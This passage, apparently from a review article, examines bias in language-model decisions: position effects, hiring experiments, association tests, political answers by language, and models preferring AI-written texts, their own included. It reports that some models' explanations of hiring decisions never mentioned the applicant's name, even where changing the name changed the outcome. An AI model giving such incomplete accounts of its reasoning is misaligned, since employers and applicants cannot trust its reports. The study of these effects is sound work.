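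The swaps also show how much of a result comes from position. If a model picks the woman 75 percent of the time when she comes first and 35 percent of the time when she comes second, the average is 55 percent, a tilt of 5 points towards women. Coming first adds another 20 points.

### Decisions matched to the word tests

Bai and colleagues wrote a decision prompt for each of the 21 stereotypes in their word-association test. In one prompt, the model writes short profiles of two preschoolers, one Black and one White, who are entering a drawing competition. It then suggests which child should draw the word "painful" and which should draw "joyful". Giving "painful" to the Black child scores 1, and the reverse scores 0. Neither answer is obviously wrong on its own, but an average far from 0.5 is a sign of bias.

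*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, lists the prompts and the scores. Other prompts ask which of two family members should take a physics class, or which of two friends to invite to a conference and which to a picnic. The table shows the average scores in three of the four versions of the test.

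| Model | Main version | First rewording | Second rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| All models | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

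An average of 0.65 means that the models made the stereotypical choice about 65 times in 100. These averages did not rise with model size, unlike the word-association scores. The bias was largest in hiring, where the models tended to recommend Asian, Arab, Hispanic and Black applicants for the lower-status job, with averages between 0.72 and 0.78 in the main version. The average for sexual orientation was 0.43, a slight bias in favour of the gay person.

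Results for a single stereotype depend heavily on the wording. GPT-4's score for gender and careers, the test with the wedding and management workshops, was 0.86, 0.60 and 0.80 in the three versions. Its score for gender and power was 0.60, 0.52 and 0.26, so one rewording reversed the direction of the bias. Each score comes from at most 50 decisions, so a score of 0.60 is compatible with no bias.

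The models refused about 20 percent of the decisions. Bai and colleagues report no refusals for word pairing, although their tables mark some word tests as refused by the smaller models. Refusals were most common on guilt and weapons, where it is easy to tell what the prompts test. One prompt has the model guess which of two teenagers on the street, one Black and one White, is holding a grenade and which is holding a bottle. In the main version, Claude 3 Opus has no score on six of the 21 stereotypes because it refused them. The averages exclude refusals. Counting each refusal as an unbiased 0.5 would lower an average of 0.65 to 0.62.

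The people in these decisions are also not really matched, because the model writes their profiles. In one printed answer, GPT-4 recommended Jason to head a project and Sandra to support him, citing his confidence and her "submissive and obedient qualities", all of which it had just invented. The stereotype may have entered when the model wrote the profiles, and the decision may have followed reasonably from them. That makes no difference to a user who has the model do both steps, but a company screening real CVs would only have it make the decision.

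The order of the people and options may also matter. The printed templates name the marginalised person first and the stereotypical option first. Bai and colleagues describe shuffling the order in the word test but don't mention doing so for the decisions. If the prompts always kept that order, a model's tendency to match the first person with the first option would look like bias.

### Judging one person or comparing two

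Bai and colleagues chose comparisons because research on people had found that comparisons reveal more bias than separate judgements. To check this with GPT-4, they had it write a single profile and answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether Ben should lead a workshop on home life. They turned the answers into a score from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes).

| Person | Favourable task | Unfavourable task |
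|---|---|---|
| From the marginalised group | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| From the other group | 0.93 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 readily recommended women for science classes, with a score of 0.91, compared with 1.00 for the humanities. Most of the remaining bias came from its tendency not to give the unfavourable task to someone from the other group, such as assigning the home workshop to Ben.

Bai and colleagues suggest that alignment training may be one cause, because it often uses people's comparisons of two answers, which may have strengthened biases that appear in comparisons. A simpler reason is that the model can accept everyone when it answers a yes-or-no question about each person. Suppose a model scores CVs out of 10, selects anyone with at least 7 for an interview, and adds 0.1 for a man's name. When it reads one CV at a time, the name changes the decision only for CVs that would otherwise score between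 6.9 and 7, perhaps 2 in 100. When it has to choose between equally good CVs from a man and a woman, it picks the man every time.

Comparisons are therefore better at detecting a small preference, but they can also make it look much stronger than it is. The right test for a hiring tool matches how the company uses it. If the tool ranks applicants against each other, it may widen a gap that is small in separate judgements, as with the dialect ratings.

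### Choosing applicants

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the US think tank Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) tested twenty models on pairs of candidates. In some scenarios the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion, a university place or a loan, and in others they lost a job or a home, or took the blame for a failed project. The two candidates in a pair had different backgrounds, so Rozado ran each pair again with the genders swapped.

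Most models chose women slightly more often than men when the outcome was good, and chose both about equally often when it was bad. Removing the line that stated each candidate's gender reduced the tilt but did not eliminate it, probably because the names still indicated gender. In a similar experiment with ethnicity, the difference across all the models combined was extremely small, and it disappeared when Rozado removed the line stating ethnicity.

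A simple preference for women would have led the models to choose men more often for layoffs, while a habit of picking the woman whatever the question would have led them to choose women more often. The results for gender fit neither explanation on its own. Both tendencies could be present and cancel out when the outcome is bad, or the models may treat decisions with good and bad outcomes differently.

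The order of the candidates had a marked effect. In the scenarios with a good outcome, most models tended to choose whichever candidate came first. An applicant's place in the list would then affect the result even though it has nothing to do with the job, and an employer who does not shuffle the list could easily miss this.

Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models preferred CVs with women's names when comparing two CVs, but rated men's and women's CVs about equally when reading them one at a time. That fits the pattern in GPT-4. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that separate judgements can also be biased if the prompt resembles a real hiring task.

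One study used real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the names, so that each suggested a Black or White man or woman. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With little other context, the interview rates for Black and White applicants were nearly equal.

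Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, racial gaps of 6 to 9 percent appeared in the interview rates of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small 24B, an openly available model, the gap rose from 2 to 11 percent. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gaps were about 12 percent, and some combinations of model, company details and instruction reached 15 percent. The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

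The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks removed every phrase about valuing people from all backgrounds from Meta's description of itself, so these phrases don't seem to explain the gaps. Having the models reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. A strict standard may put more applicants near the cutoff, where a small preference can change the decision.

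Karvonen and Marks searched the models' explanations for mentions of race and gender, had another model review them, and found none. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning also never mentioned race or gender for the 63 CVs they examined where changing the name changed its decision. An employer who read the explanations would have found only ordinary reasons, such as skills or experience.

There is also evidence from inside the models that race affected the decisions. Karvonen and Marks used texts from a separate set of invented scenarios and compared the models' average internal vectors for those about Black people and those about White people. The difference gave them a direction for race, and they found another for gender. When they set the models' internal vectors for each CV to the midpoint along both directions, the gaps in four openly available models shrank to less than 2.5 percent, and usually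 to less than 1 percent.

The same adjustment worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned a college. Without it, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but adjusting for race and gender removed most of the gap, so race was probably the main cause.

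These tilts run against the traditional stereotype, while GPT-4's job recommendations in the study by Bai and colleagues followed it. The studies used different models and asked different questions. In the study by Bai and colleagues, GPT-4 matched people to jobs of different status, which draws on beliefs about who typically does which job. An interview decision is closer to an overall judgement of a person. A model could associate women with the humanities and still be more willing to interview them, just as people can hold a stereotype about a group and feel warmly towards it. Alignment training may also have pushed models so strongly away from disadvantaging certain groups that they now favour them, but none of these experiments tested that.

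### Stated principles and concrete choices

Researchers have used similar designs for preferences that do not involve a choice between social groups. In *Alignment Revisited*, the researchers wrote 23 general questions about matters such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, then tested whether models followed their answers in specific situations. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often the model endorsed a principle, and measured the deviation as

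D = | P(principle in the scenario) − P(principle in general) |

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in only half of the scenarios, D is 0.4. D averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers could not calculate D for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions, even though they offered only two options. It did make choices in the concrete scenarios.

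In one scenario, GPT-4.1 played Peter, who is attractive, earns $80,000 and must choose between a very attractive woman who earns $70,000 and an average-looking one who earns $90,000. It chose the more attractive woman. When the same person was called Kate and the options were men, it chose the one who earned more. The options were in the same order both times, so position cannot explain the change. GPT-4.1 justified Kate's choice by saying that people look for compatible partners, and did not mention her gender.

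This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 links women with an interest in money, but weaker evidence that it broke a principle. The general question was whether people care more about looks than financial success when choosing a partner, while in the scenario the model predicted one woman's choice. Another example has a similar problem. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and had a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five. It would not have the car swerve into two people. The researchers count this as a deviation, but agreeing to sacrifice one person does not commit anyone to sacrificing two.

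The researchers also calculated Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.70 and Gemini 0.42, and they conclude that GPT-4.1's internal reasoning changes more with context. But both measures use only the models' answers. The divergence becomes very large when a model almost always gives the same answer to the general question and then chooses differently in a scenario, so a large value can be explained without referring to internal reasoning.

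Mahajan and colleagues object more broadly that a forced choice between two options gives the same result whether a model has a strong preference, a weak one or none. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the test itself.

### Political answers in different languages

The language of a question can also act as a hidden cue. In *The Hidden Bias*, Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave eight models the Political Compass Test, which uses people's responses to statements to place them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. The models could only agree or disagree with each statement. In English, all eight scored left of centre and libertarian.

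Löhr and colleagues then compared two changes. In one, the prompt stayed in English but told the model to answer as, for example, a French-speaking person. In the other, they gave the model the test in French without saying who was answering. The table shows how far the answers moved on scales from −1 to 1. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right or towards authoritarian views.

| Model and language | Economic, persona named | Economic, test translated | Social, persona named | Social, test translated |
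|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, French | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Czech | 0.15 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Czech | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Translating the test usually had a larger effect than specifying a persona who speaks the language. Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed its answers for a French-speaking persona but changed them clearly when the statements were in French. The Llama models changed little in either case. On the economic scale, all three models in the table stayed left of centre, with GPT-4.1 mini moving from −0.83 to about −0.33 in Czech. On the social scale, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite moved from −0.25 to about 0.11 in Czech, which put it on the authoritarian side.

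Löhr and colleagues call the effect of the translated test an implicit stereotype, meaning that the model adjusts its politics to what it expects of people who speak the language. Alternatively, the model may have learned different political opinions from Czech text than from English text, without any view of Czech speakers. Small changes of meaning in translation could have the same effect, and the researchers had people check only some of the translated statements. The test is also controversial because its results can change with the wording of the prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a political score measured in English may not apply to a user who writes in another language.

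### Condemning a judgement the model has made

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether models apply the same standard to themselves and to others. They repeated a 2019 experiment by Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji in which people used the fact that most pilots are men when they estimated who was a pilot, then criticised someone else for a similar judgement about a doctor.

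Vitali and Banaji ran 840 sessions each with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each session, the model read about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant, and estimated the chance that the man was the pilot. It then read that one of them had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated again. After some unrelated questions, it read that another man and woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It rated how intelligent, accurate, fair and just Person X's statement was, each from 1 to 7.

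Both models had given the man a higher chance of being the pilot, by a wider margin than people did. Both then condemned Person X, with median ratings of 2 from GPT-4o and 1 from Claude, compared with 3 or 4 from people. In another experiment, the models divided up to 30 cents of imaginary money. Claude gave Person X nothing but gave 15 cents to someone who thought the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors. GPT-4o gave about 15 cents to both, so its low ratings did not affect how it divided the money.

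Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, but Person X's judgement may differ from the model's in an important way. Bayes' rule gives the chance that someone who has performed surgery is a doctor:

P(doctor | surgery) = d p / [ d p + n (1 − p) ]

Here p is the chance that the person is a doctor before we know about the surgery, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery, and n is the share of nurses who do. Suppose p is 0.73 for a man and 0.27 for a woman, based on GPT-4o's median estimate in a similar task, and d is 0.4. If 2 percent of nurses perform surgery, then once we know about the surgery, the chance that the person is a doctor is 98 percent for the man and 88 percent for the woman, and Person X is right. If no nurses perform surgery, the chance is 100 percent for both, and Person X is wrong.

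Vitali and Banaji asked the models what share of nurses perform surgery, and the models answered exactly zero in 99 to 100 percent of sessions. Given that answer, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery are equally certain to be doctors, which is consistent with the low ratings for accuracy. People more often thought that some nurses perform surgery, so the charge of hypocrisy applies better to them.

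This does not explain why Claude gave the lowest possible score for fairness and justice in every session. Vitali and Banaji acknowledge that a model may be reacting to a familiar taboo claim about gender, or may infer that Person X is likely prejudiced. They reply that the contradiction remains whatever its cause, because the same model used gender in its own estimate minutes earlier. A better test would have Person X say, before anyone has spoken to air traffic control, that the man is more likely to be the pilot, so that the model judges the same estimate it made.

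### When a tilt is a preference the model denies

A tilt is evidence of a preference only if it persists when the researcher changes details that should not matter. GPT-4's tendency to link men with careers stayed on the same side of 0.5 in all three versions of the decision test, but its score for gender and power did not, so that result reflects the wording more than a preference. If a tilt disappears when the researcher swaps the order of the candidates, it was a position bias. A tilt may also reflect accurate knowledge. A model that guesses that an unknown pilot is a man is using a true statistic, and that guess is weak evidence of whom it would hire as a pilot.

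A model can consistently favor one option even when its preference is weak. If it picks the woman in every matched pair of candidates, gender may matter only enough to break a tie. To find out, a researcher can give the man one more year of experience, then two, and see when the model's choice changes. The researcher can also allow "either" as an answer, though some models will choose it nearly every time.

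The model denies the preference only if it also gives an answer that contradicts its choice. GPT-4's rejection of the claim that women are bad at managing people does not quite do this, since one can reject the claim and still think that Ben suits the management workshop better than Julia. A closer test would be to ask the model whether gender should affect who leads a workshop. If it answered no and still favoured Ben after every swap, its answer would conflict with its choices.

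The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks come closest to this. They instructed the models to ignore race and gender, but changing only the applicant's name changed some decisions. The models' explanations did not mention the name's influence, but they did not deny it either. Asking a model whether it would have decided differently if the applicant had had another name would make it either admit or deny that influence.

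## Whether association scores predict decisions

A word-association test needs only one short prompt and a little arithmetic. Testing decisions takes far more work because each kind of decision needs its own scenarios, and people use models for almost every kind. If high association scores reliably predicted biased decisions, the short test could replace much of that work. In people, IAT scores predict behaviour towards social groups only weakly. Bai and colleagues found a clearer link in GPT-4, but studies of more realistic tasks have mostly found little or no link.

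### The link in GPT-4

Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do a word-association test, write profiles of two people and then make a decision about them, all in response to one prompt. From 617 such runs, they estimated how the association score relates to the decision. They used logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that can go only two ways, and the result was

log (p / (1 − p)) = 0.457 + 0.986 s

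Here s is the association score in that run, from −1 to 1, and p is the probability that the decision goes against the marginalised group. The odds are p / (1 − p). If 80 of 100 decisions go against the group, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4.

Adding 1 to s adds 0.986 to the logarithm, which multiplies the odds by e^0.986, or 2.68. Bai and colleagues write that the "chance" of a discriminatory decision increases by about 2.68, which is easy to misread as a probability 2.68 times as high. The equation gives these values:

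| Association score | Odds of a biased decision | Probability of a biased decision |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.59 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.58 | 61% |
| 1 | 4.23 | 81% |

The probability that GPT-4 made the stereotypical decision rose from about 61 percent with no association to 81 percent with the strongest possible one, an increase of about a third. A score of zero therefore did not mean that its decisions were even-handed. If the prompts always listed people and options in the same order, position bias may account for part of this tilt.

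Scores from word vectors are related to the word-association scores but predicted the decisions less well. In their supplement, Bai and colleagues rate both predictors on a scale where 0 means no better than giving every decision the same probability. The word-association score reached 0.097 and the vector score 0.015. Their ordinary correlations with single decisions were .35 and .19, respectively.

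The vectors came from a different OpenAI model, which gave GPT-4's own word pairings an advantage in predicting its decisions. Bai and colleagues removed that advantage in a test of Llama 3 8B Chat by taking the vectors from the model's own last layer. These vectors did not predict the model's decisions. The association score did, with a coefficient of 0.95, but only 133 of 210 responses were usable and the margin of error ran from 0.09 to 1.81.

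### Two tasks in one prompt

Bai and colleagues combined the tasks so they could match each association score with one decision, much as psychologists match a person's IAT score with that person's behaviour. A model has no lasting individual differences of this kind, but it can pair the words differently each time it runs, so each run can serve as one participant.

The drawback is that GPT-4's word list was still in its context when it made the decision. If it has just written "wedding – Julia" and "management – Ben" and is then asked who should lead the workshops on weddings and management, it can repeat the list. The list may then cause the decision, instead of revealing a preference that would have affected the decision anyway. This is a realistic worry, since Rajwal and colleagues changed models' answers by putting biased or unbiased reasoning into the prompts. Ordinary users do not ask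 for a word list before they ask who should run a workshop.

Researchers could test whether the list of word pairs affects a model's decisions by reversing the pairs and seeing whether the decisions reverse too. They could also run the association and decision tests in separate conversations and compare averages. Bai and colleagues' main results allow a rough comparison because they ran the two tests separately. Association scores tended to rise with model size, but bias in decisions seemed unrelated to size. Eight models are too few to establish a link between the two measures or rule one out, but this pattern gives little reason to rank models by their association scores.

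The experiment with yes-or-no decisions also began with the word pairing, but GPT-4 made far fewer biased decisions in it. So the word pairing did not force a biased decision when the model could recommend everyone.

Bai and colleagues describe the correlation as mainly a "sanity check", because the decisions used the same groups and words as the association test. They leave open how well the test predicts other kinds of decisions.

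### Strong associations, equal cover letters

Cover letters are a harder test because they are less like a word list. Morehouse, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Transmission in Large Language Models*, confirmed that GPT-4 strongly associates surgeons with men and nurses with women. They then had a model write cover letters, each based on a list of the applicant's features and signed with a man's or a woman's name, and use the letters to choose which of two applicants to hire.

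GPT-4 wrote equally strong letters for men and women and judged men's and women's writing equally. The researchers also found its evaluations of letters reasonable, which matters because a judge that picked letters at random would also treat men and women equally. The method compares two applicants, the format that brought out the most bias in Bai and colleagues' experiments, so the format cannot explain the lack of bias.

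A more likely explanation is that a cover letter gives the model more information than the word-association prompt does. The letter describes experience and skills, which are better reasons for a choice than a name is. The finding still covers only one model and one kind of stereotype, and a model that judges letters it wrote itself may miss differences an employer would notice.

A model's decisions can even be biased in the opposite direction from its associations. GPT-4o scored about as high as GPT-4 on the word-association test, which would suggest a bias toward men and White applicants. But when Karvonen and Marks gave GPT-4o realistic hiring prompts, it invited women and Black applicants to interviews more often than men and White applicants.

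### Short tests and long texts

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) asked whether short tests of gender and occupation predict bias in longer texts. In one test, the model reads a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to say whom "he" refers to. Another measures how likely the model is to follow "accountant is" with a male word, such as "his", or a female word, such as "her".

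For the longer texts, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, short profiles of people using a product, and simple paragraphs for people learning English. The prompts named 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. The researchers counted the pronouns in each text to class it as about a man or a woman.

They then applied the same three measures to the short tests and the long texts. Neutrality is the average size of the gap between the shares of men and women, skew is the average gap in favor of men, and stereotype is the tendency to match the usual gender for the job. Suppose a model makes nine of ten engineers men and nine of ten nurses women. The gap is 0.8 for each job, so neutrality is 0.8. Stereotype is also 0.8, but skew is 0 because the two gaps cancel out.

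The short tests were a poor guide to bias in the long texts. In an earlier version of the study, Lum and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter model looked least biased on all three short measures, but in the long texts it was least biased in only two of the nine combinations of measure and writing task. Picking one of the three models at random would be right in three of the nine on average. In the full study, rank correlations between short tests and long texts averaged 0.12 and ranged from −0.39 to 0.57.

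The full study covered only nine models, so a rank correlation must reach at least 0.7 to be statistically significant. A moderate link is therefore still possible, but choosing the model with the best short-test score gave no dependable benefit in the study. None of the short tests was the word-association prompt, although they also measure links between words.

Lum and colleagues found little agreement among the three writing tasks either. A model could write balanced bedtime stories but unbalanced language exercises. If realistic tasks do not predict each other, no short test could predict all of them, and it makes little sense to treat a model's gender bias as one quantity.

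Earlier research had also mostly found that bias scores taken from inside a model do little to predict how it performs on a task. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) questions how far that conclusion extends, noting that the earlier studies did not cover models of the current type adapted through prompts. The paper warns that wrongly assuming bias does not carry over to adapted models could have serious consequences.

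A test that only asks a model to recognise bias can also miss bias in the long texts the model writes. In *StereoTales* (2026), a study by Giskard, which sells AI testing tools, 23 leading models wrote stories, and all of them produced harmful stereotypes. Some were stereotypes that the same model had labelled harmful when asked.

### Altruism in words and in choices

The same question arises for preferences that do not concern social groups. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) compared associations, self-descriptions and choices in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

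For the associations, the models sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", under "self-interest" or "other-interest". For the choices, they advised a friend in 17 scenarios, each with one selfish and one generous option. In one scenario, the friend had $100 and could keep it or donate it all. For the self-descriptions, they rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7, and Andric converted the average to a percentage.

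| Model | Association score | Generous choices | Self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 85% | 81% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.99 | 56% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.96 | 48% | 79% |
| Average of 24 models | 0.87 | 66% | 78% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Nemo had the same association score, but one made the generous choice far more often. Across all 24 models, association scores correlated with choices at .22 (confidence interval −.19 to .57), and self-descriptions correlated with choices at .36. Neither correlation was significant. If the true correlation for association scores is .22, a study would need about 160 models to detect it reliably. Andric's pilot study of eight models had found a correlation of −.63, which shows how much correlations can vary in small samples.

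The association test was also unlikely to predict decisions. "Greedy" means selfish, so a model can sort it under self-interest from the word's meaning, and ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9. Andric acknowledges that the test is closer to a test of word meanings than to an IAT. When nearly every model scores high, the scores can't explain differences in how generously the models choose.

Andric also concludes that the models overestimate their altruism by 12 percentage points. This is doubtful because rating oneself 5.65 out of 7 is not the same as predicting that one will make the generous choice 78 percent of the time. The choices were also advice to a friend, and some selfish options were sensible. In one scenario, the friend can swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model may recommend waiting because the friend could drown too.

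### Sorting the tests by level

Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, propose EcoLevels, a framework that helps explain these mixed results. It sorts tests into three levels according to what the model has to do. They assign levels to the word-association prompt and the cover letters, and their definitions suggest where the other tests belong.

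| Level | What the model does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Links words or ideas without a practical task | Word-association prompt, "accountant is", sorting "greedy" |
| Task-dependent decisions | Makes a choice in an artificial scenario | Who leads the workshop, whether a friend should donate $100 |
| Naturalistic output | Does what a real user might request | Cover letters, bedtime stories |

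The framework also considers ecological validity, here meaning how closely a test matches the task the researcher wants to know about. A word-association test has high ecological validity for finding out whether a model links surgeons with men, but low validity for finding out whether the model will harm women who apply for jobs. A similar principle in psychology is that a measure predicts behaviour best when both are equally specific. In one study of a workplace dispute over Black hairstyles, people's implicit attitudes to hair texture predicted their judgements better than their general attitudes to Black people did.

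This explains much of the evidence. Bai and colleagues used the same names and words in the association test and the decisions, and found a link. The cover letters and bedtime stories were two levels away from the short tests, and the link was weak or absent. The altruism choices were only one level away from the word sorting, but their content was quite different, so closeness of content seems to matter as well as level.

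Morehouse and colleagues predict that tests of similar biases will correlate better within a level than between levels, because alignment training should affect tests of the same level in similar ways. But Lum and colleagues' three writing tasks disagreed with each other, which suggests that sharing a level is not enough to make tests agree. Morehouse and colleagues also expect less bias in realistic tasks involving prominent groups and important decisions, such as women in hiring, because developers work hardest on those. Biases about weight, age or disability may receive less attention. The cover letters fit this prediction, but Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favour of women and Black applicants, which suggests that training could also overcorrect.

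The levels are points on a continuum, and some tests are hard to place. A researcher could also skip the framework and test the exact task that matters, which is the better choice for a company that uses a model only to screen CVs. Developers of general-purpose models cannot list every use in advance, and long outputs cost more to test, so they still need some way to decide what to test.

### When a high score is a useful warning

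An association test can help a developer choose which stereotypes to examine first in a given model. In Bai and colleagues' combined prompts, a stereotype's average association score correlated at .65 with its average decision score. If both scores follow a bell curve, a stereotype above the median on associations has about a 73 percent chance of being above the median on decisions. With a correlation of .12, the average in Lum and colleagues' study, that chance is only 54 percent.

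An association score is most useful as a warning when the decision resembles the test, for example when a model must match two people to two roles and knows little about them except their names. It is much less useful when the model has a detailed CV to judge, can accept everyone, or writes a long text. The score also cannot show which of two models is safer to use in hiring, or which group a hiring tool will favour. The decision test is still needed when the score is low, because GPT-4 often made the stereotypical choice even in runs where its word pairings showed no bias.

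## Choices between human-written and AI-written texts

An AI assistant often chooses between things it knows only from a written description, such as products in an online shop or job applicants. People write some of these descriptions and language models write others. If an assistant favours AI-written text, it will also tend to favour the products and people that AI has described, even though its task is not to judge the writing.

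### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested for this bias using 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human descriptions were the sellers' texts, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia plot summaries. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote their own descriptions of the same items.

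The researchers tried to keep the facts the same in the human and AI versions. For each product, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features without any sales talk, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract. They had a word limit because their abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the originals. For the films, they received only the title and year and had to rely on their training, so their summaries may have contained different facts.

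The same five models then acted as assistants. Each prompt contained a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. Depending on the prompt, the model chose a product to recommend, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy. It was not asked which text was better, and the prompt did not mention AI, so the choice is an indirect measure of the model's preference between the two kinds of writing.

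### What people chose

The models usually picked the item with the AI-written description. This alone would not be strong evidence of bias, because the AI descriptions might have been clearer or more informative. Laurito and colleagues therefore had 13 research assistants make the same choices, six for each kind of item, without telling them who had written each description. They count a model's preference as bias only to the extent that it exceeds the research assistants' preference. The table shows the percentage of choices in which each group picked the AI-written description.

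| Items | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-4's text, models | GPT-3.5's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

The result for GPT-4's product descriptions is the strongest. Each of the five models chose them between 77 and 95 percent of the time, and *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) confirmed this range from the original counts. People chose them only 36 percent of the time, so it is hard to argue that they were better by human standards. For papers and films, people also leaned towards GPT-4's text, so part of the models' preference there may be a response to better writing. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, there was no gap.

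The argument depends on only six human assistants. An unlucky choice of assistants is unlikely to explain a gap of 53 points on products, but it could explain a gap of 12 points on films. The assistants could also answer that they had no preference, while the models had to pick one item. If those answers counted against the AI text, the human percentages are too low.

The comparison also assumes that people judge the texts without a bias of their own. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, which concerns answers to questions about global health, human evaluators had 2.65 times the odds of giving a higher rating to an answer by a person. The corresponding figure was 1.23 for GPT-5 and answers from its own model family, and 1.66 for Gemini. The human answers may have deserved their ratings, but if people favour human writing for its own sake, that bias accounts for some of the gap between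 people and models.

### How position bias hides a preference

Laurito and colleagues showed the models every pair in both orders, so a bias toward one position could not create a false preference, but it could still hide a real one.

A model's tendency to choose whichever description comes first can make a strong preference for AI text look weak. Suppose a model reads 100 pairs, each with one human-written and one AI-written description, in both orders, and so makes 200 choices. In 160 of them, it picks the description that comes first. The AI text comes first in half of these, so it wins 80. In the other 40, the model chooses based on the descriptions themselves and picks the AI text 36 times, or 90 percent. In total, the AI text wins 116 of the 200 choices, or only 58 percent.

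Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar bias, choosing the first product 73 percent of the time. In Żatuchin's re-analysis, the order of the products determined the model's choice in 72 percent of the pairs that included its own descriptions, and the model chose the AI text 63 percent of the time overall. This implies that it chose the AI text in about 96 percent of the remaining pairs. Because position bias pulls results towards 50 percent, Laurito and colleagues' averages probably understate some models' preference for AI text.

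### Style or authorship

In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter in the journal that published the study, Yu (2025) accepted the main finding but questioned its interpretation. Laurito and colleagues had modelled their design on discrimination studies that send employers the same application under names from different ethnic groups. Their prompts did not name an author, however, so Yu argued that the models may respond to surface features of style without recognising who wrote the text. Yu also suggested that amateur human writing may be less polished, and that a preference for fluent, concise text could reflect efficiency more than prejudice.

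In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) pointed out that shops often hire professionals to describe their products and that researchers take great care over abstracts. They argued that if the AI text were simply more effective, people should have preferred it as often as the models did. They were less committed to identity as the explanation, and allowed that the models may be reacting to a characteristic AI style, in a kind of halo effect where they treat the style of a description as evidence about the product. They still consider this a mistake that harms people in the same way.

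The reply is convincing for products, where people and models disagreed most, but weaker for films, where the difference was small and the models' summaries may have contained different information. Neither side claimed to have shown that the models recognise AI authorship. Whether models respond to authorship or to style matters little to a seller whose product loses, but it affects the remedy. If the cause is style, anyone can avoid the penalty by having a model rewrite the text. Laurito and colleagues worry about this because people would then have to pay for access to a good model to get a fair hearing.

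### CVs written by people and by models

In hiring, applicants already use models to help write CVs, and employers use models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 human-written CVs from before AI writing tools became common. They removed the opening summary, the short paragraph in which applicants describe themselves, and had each of nine models write a new one from the rest of the CV. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the person's, seeing only the two summaries in random order.

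Xu and colleagues measure bias as the share of pairs in which the model picks its own summary, minus the share in which it picks the human-written one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own, by between 26 and 98 percentage points. These figures include the effect of any real difference in quality between the summaries, which the researchers tried to remove in two ways.

The first was a regression that took account of features such as length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the CV. It estimates β, the advantage that remains for the model's own summary, on a logarithmic scale of odds. The bias is then

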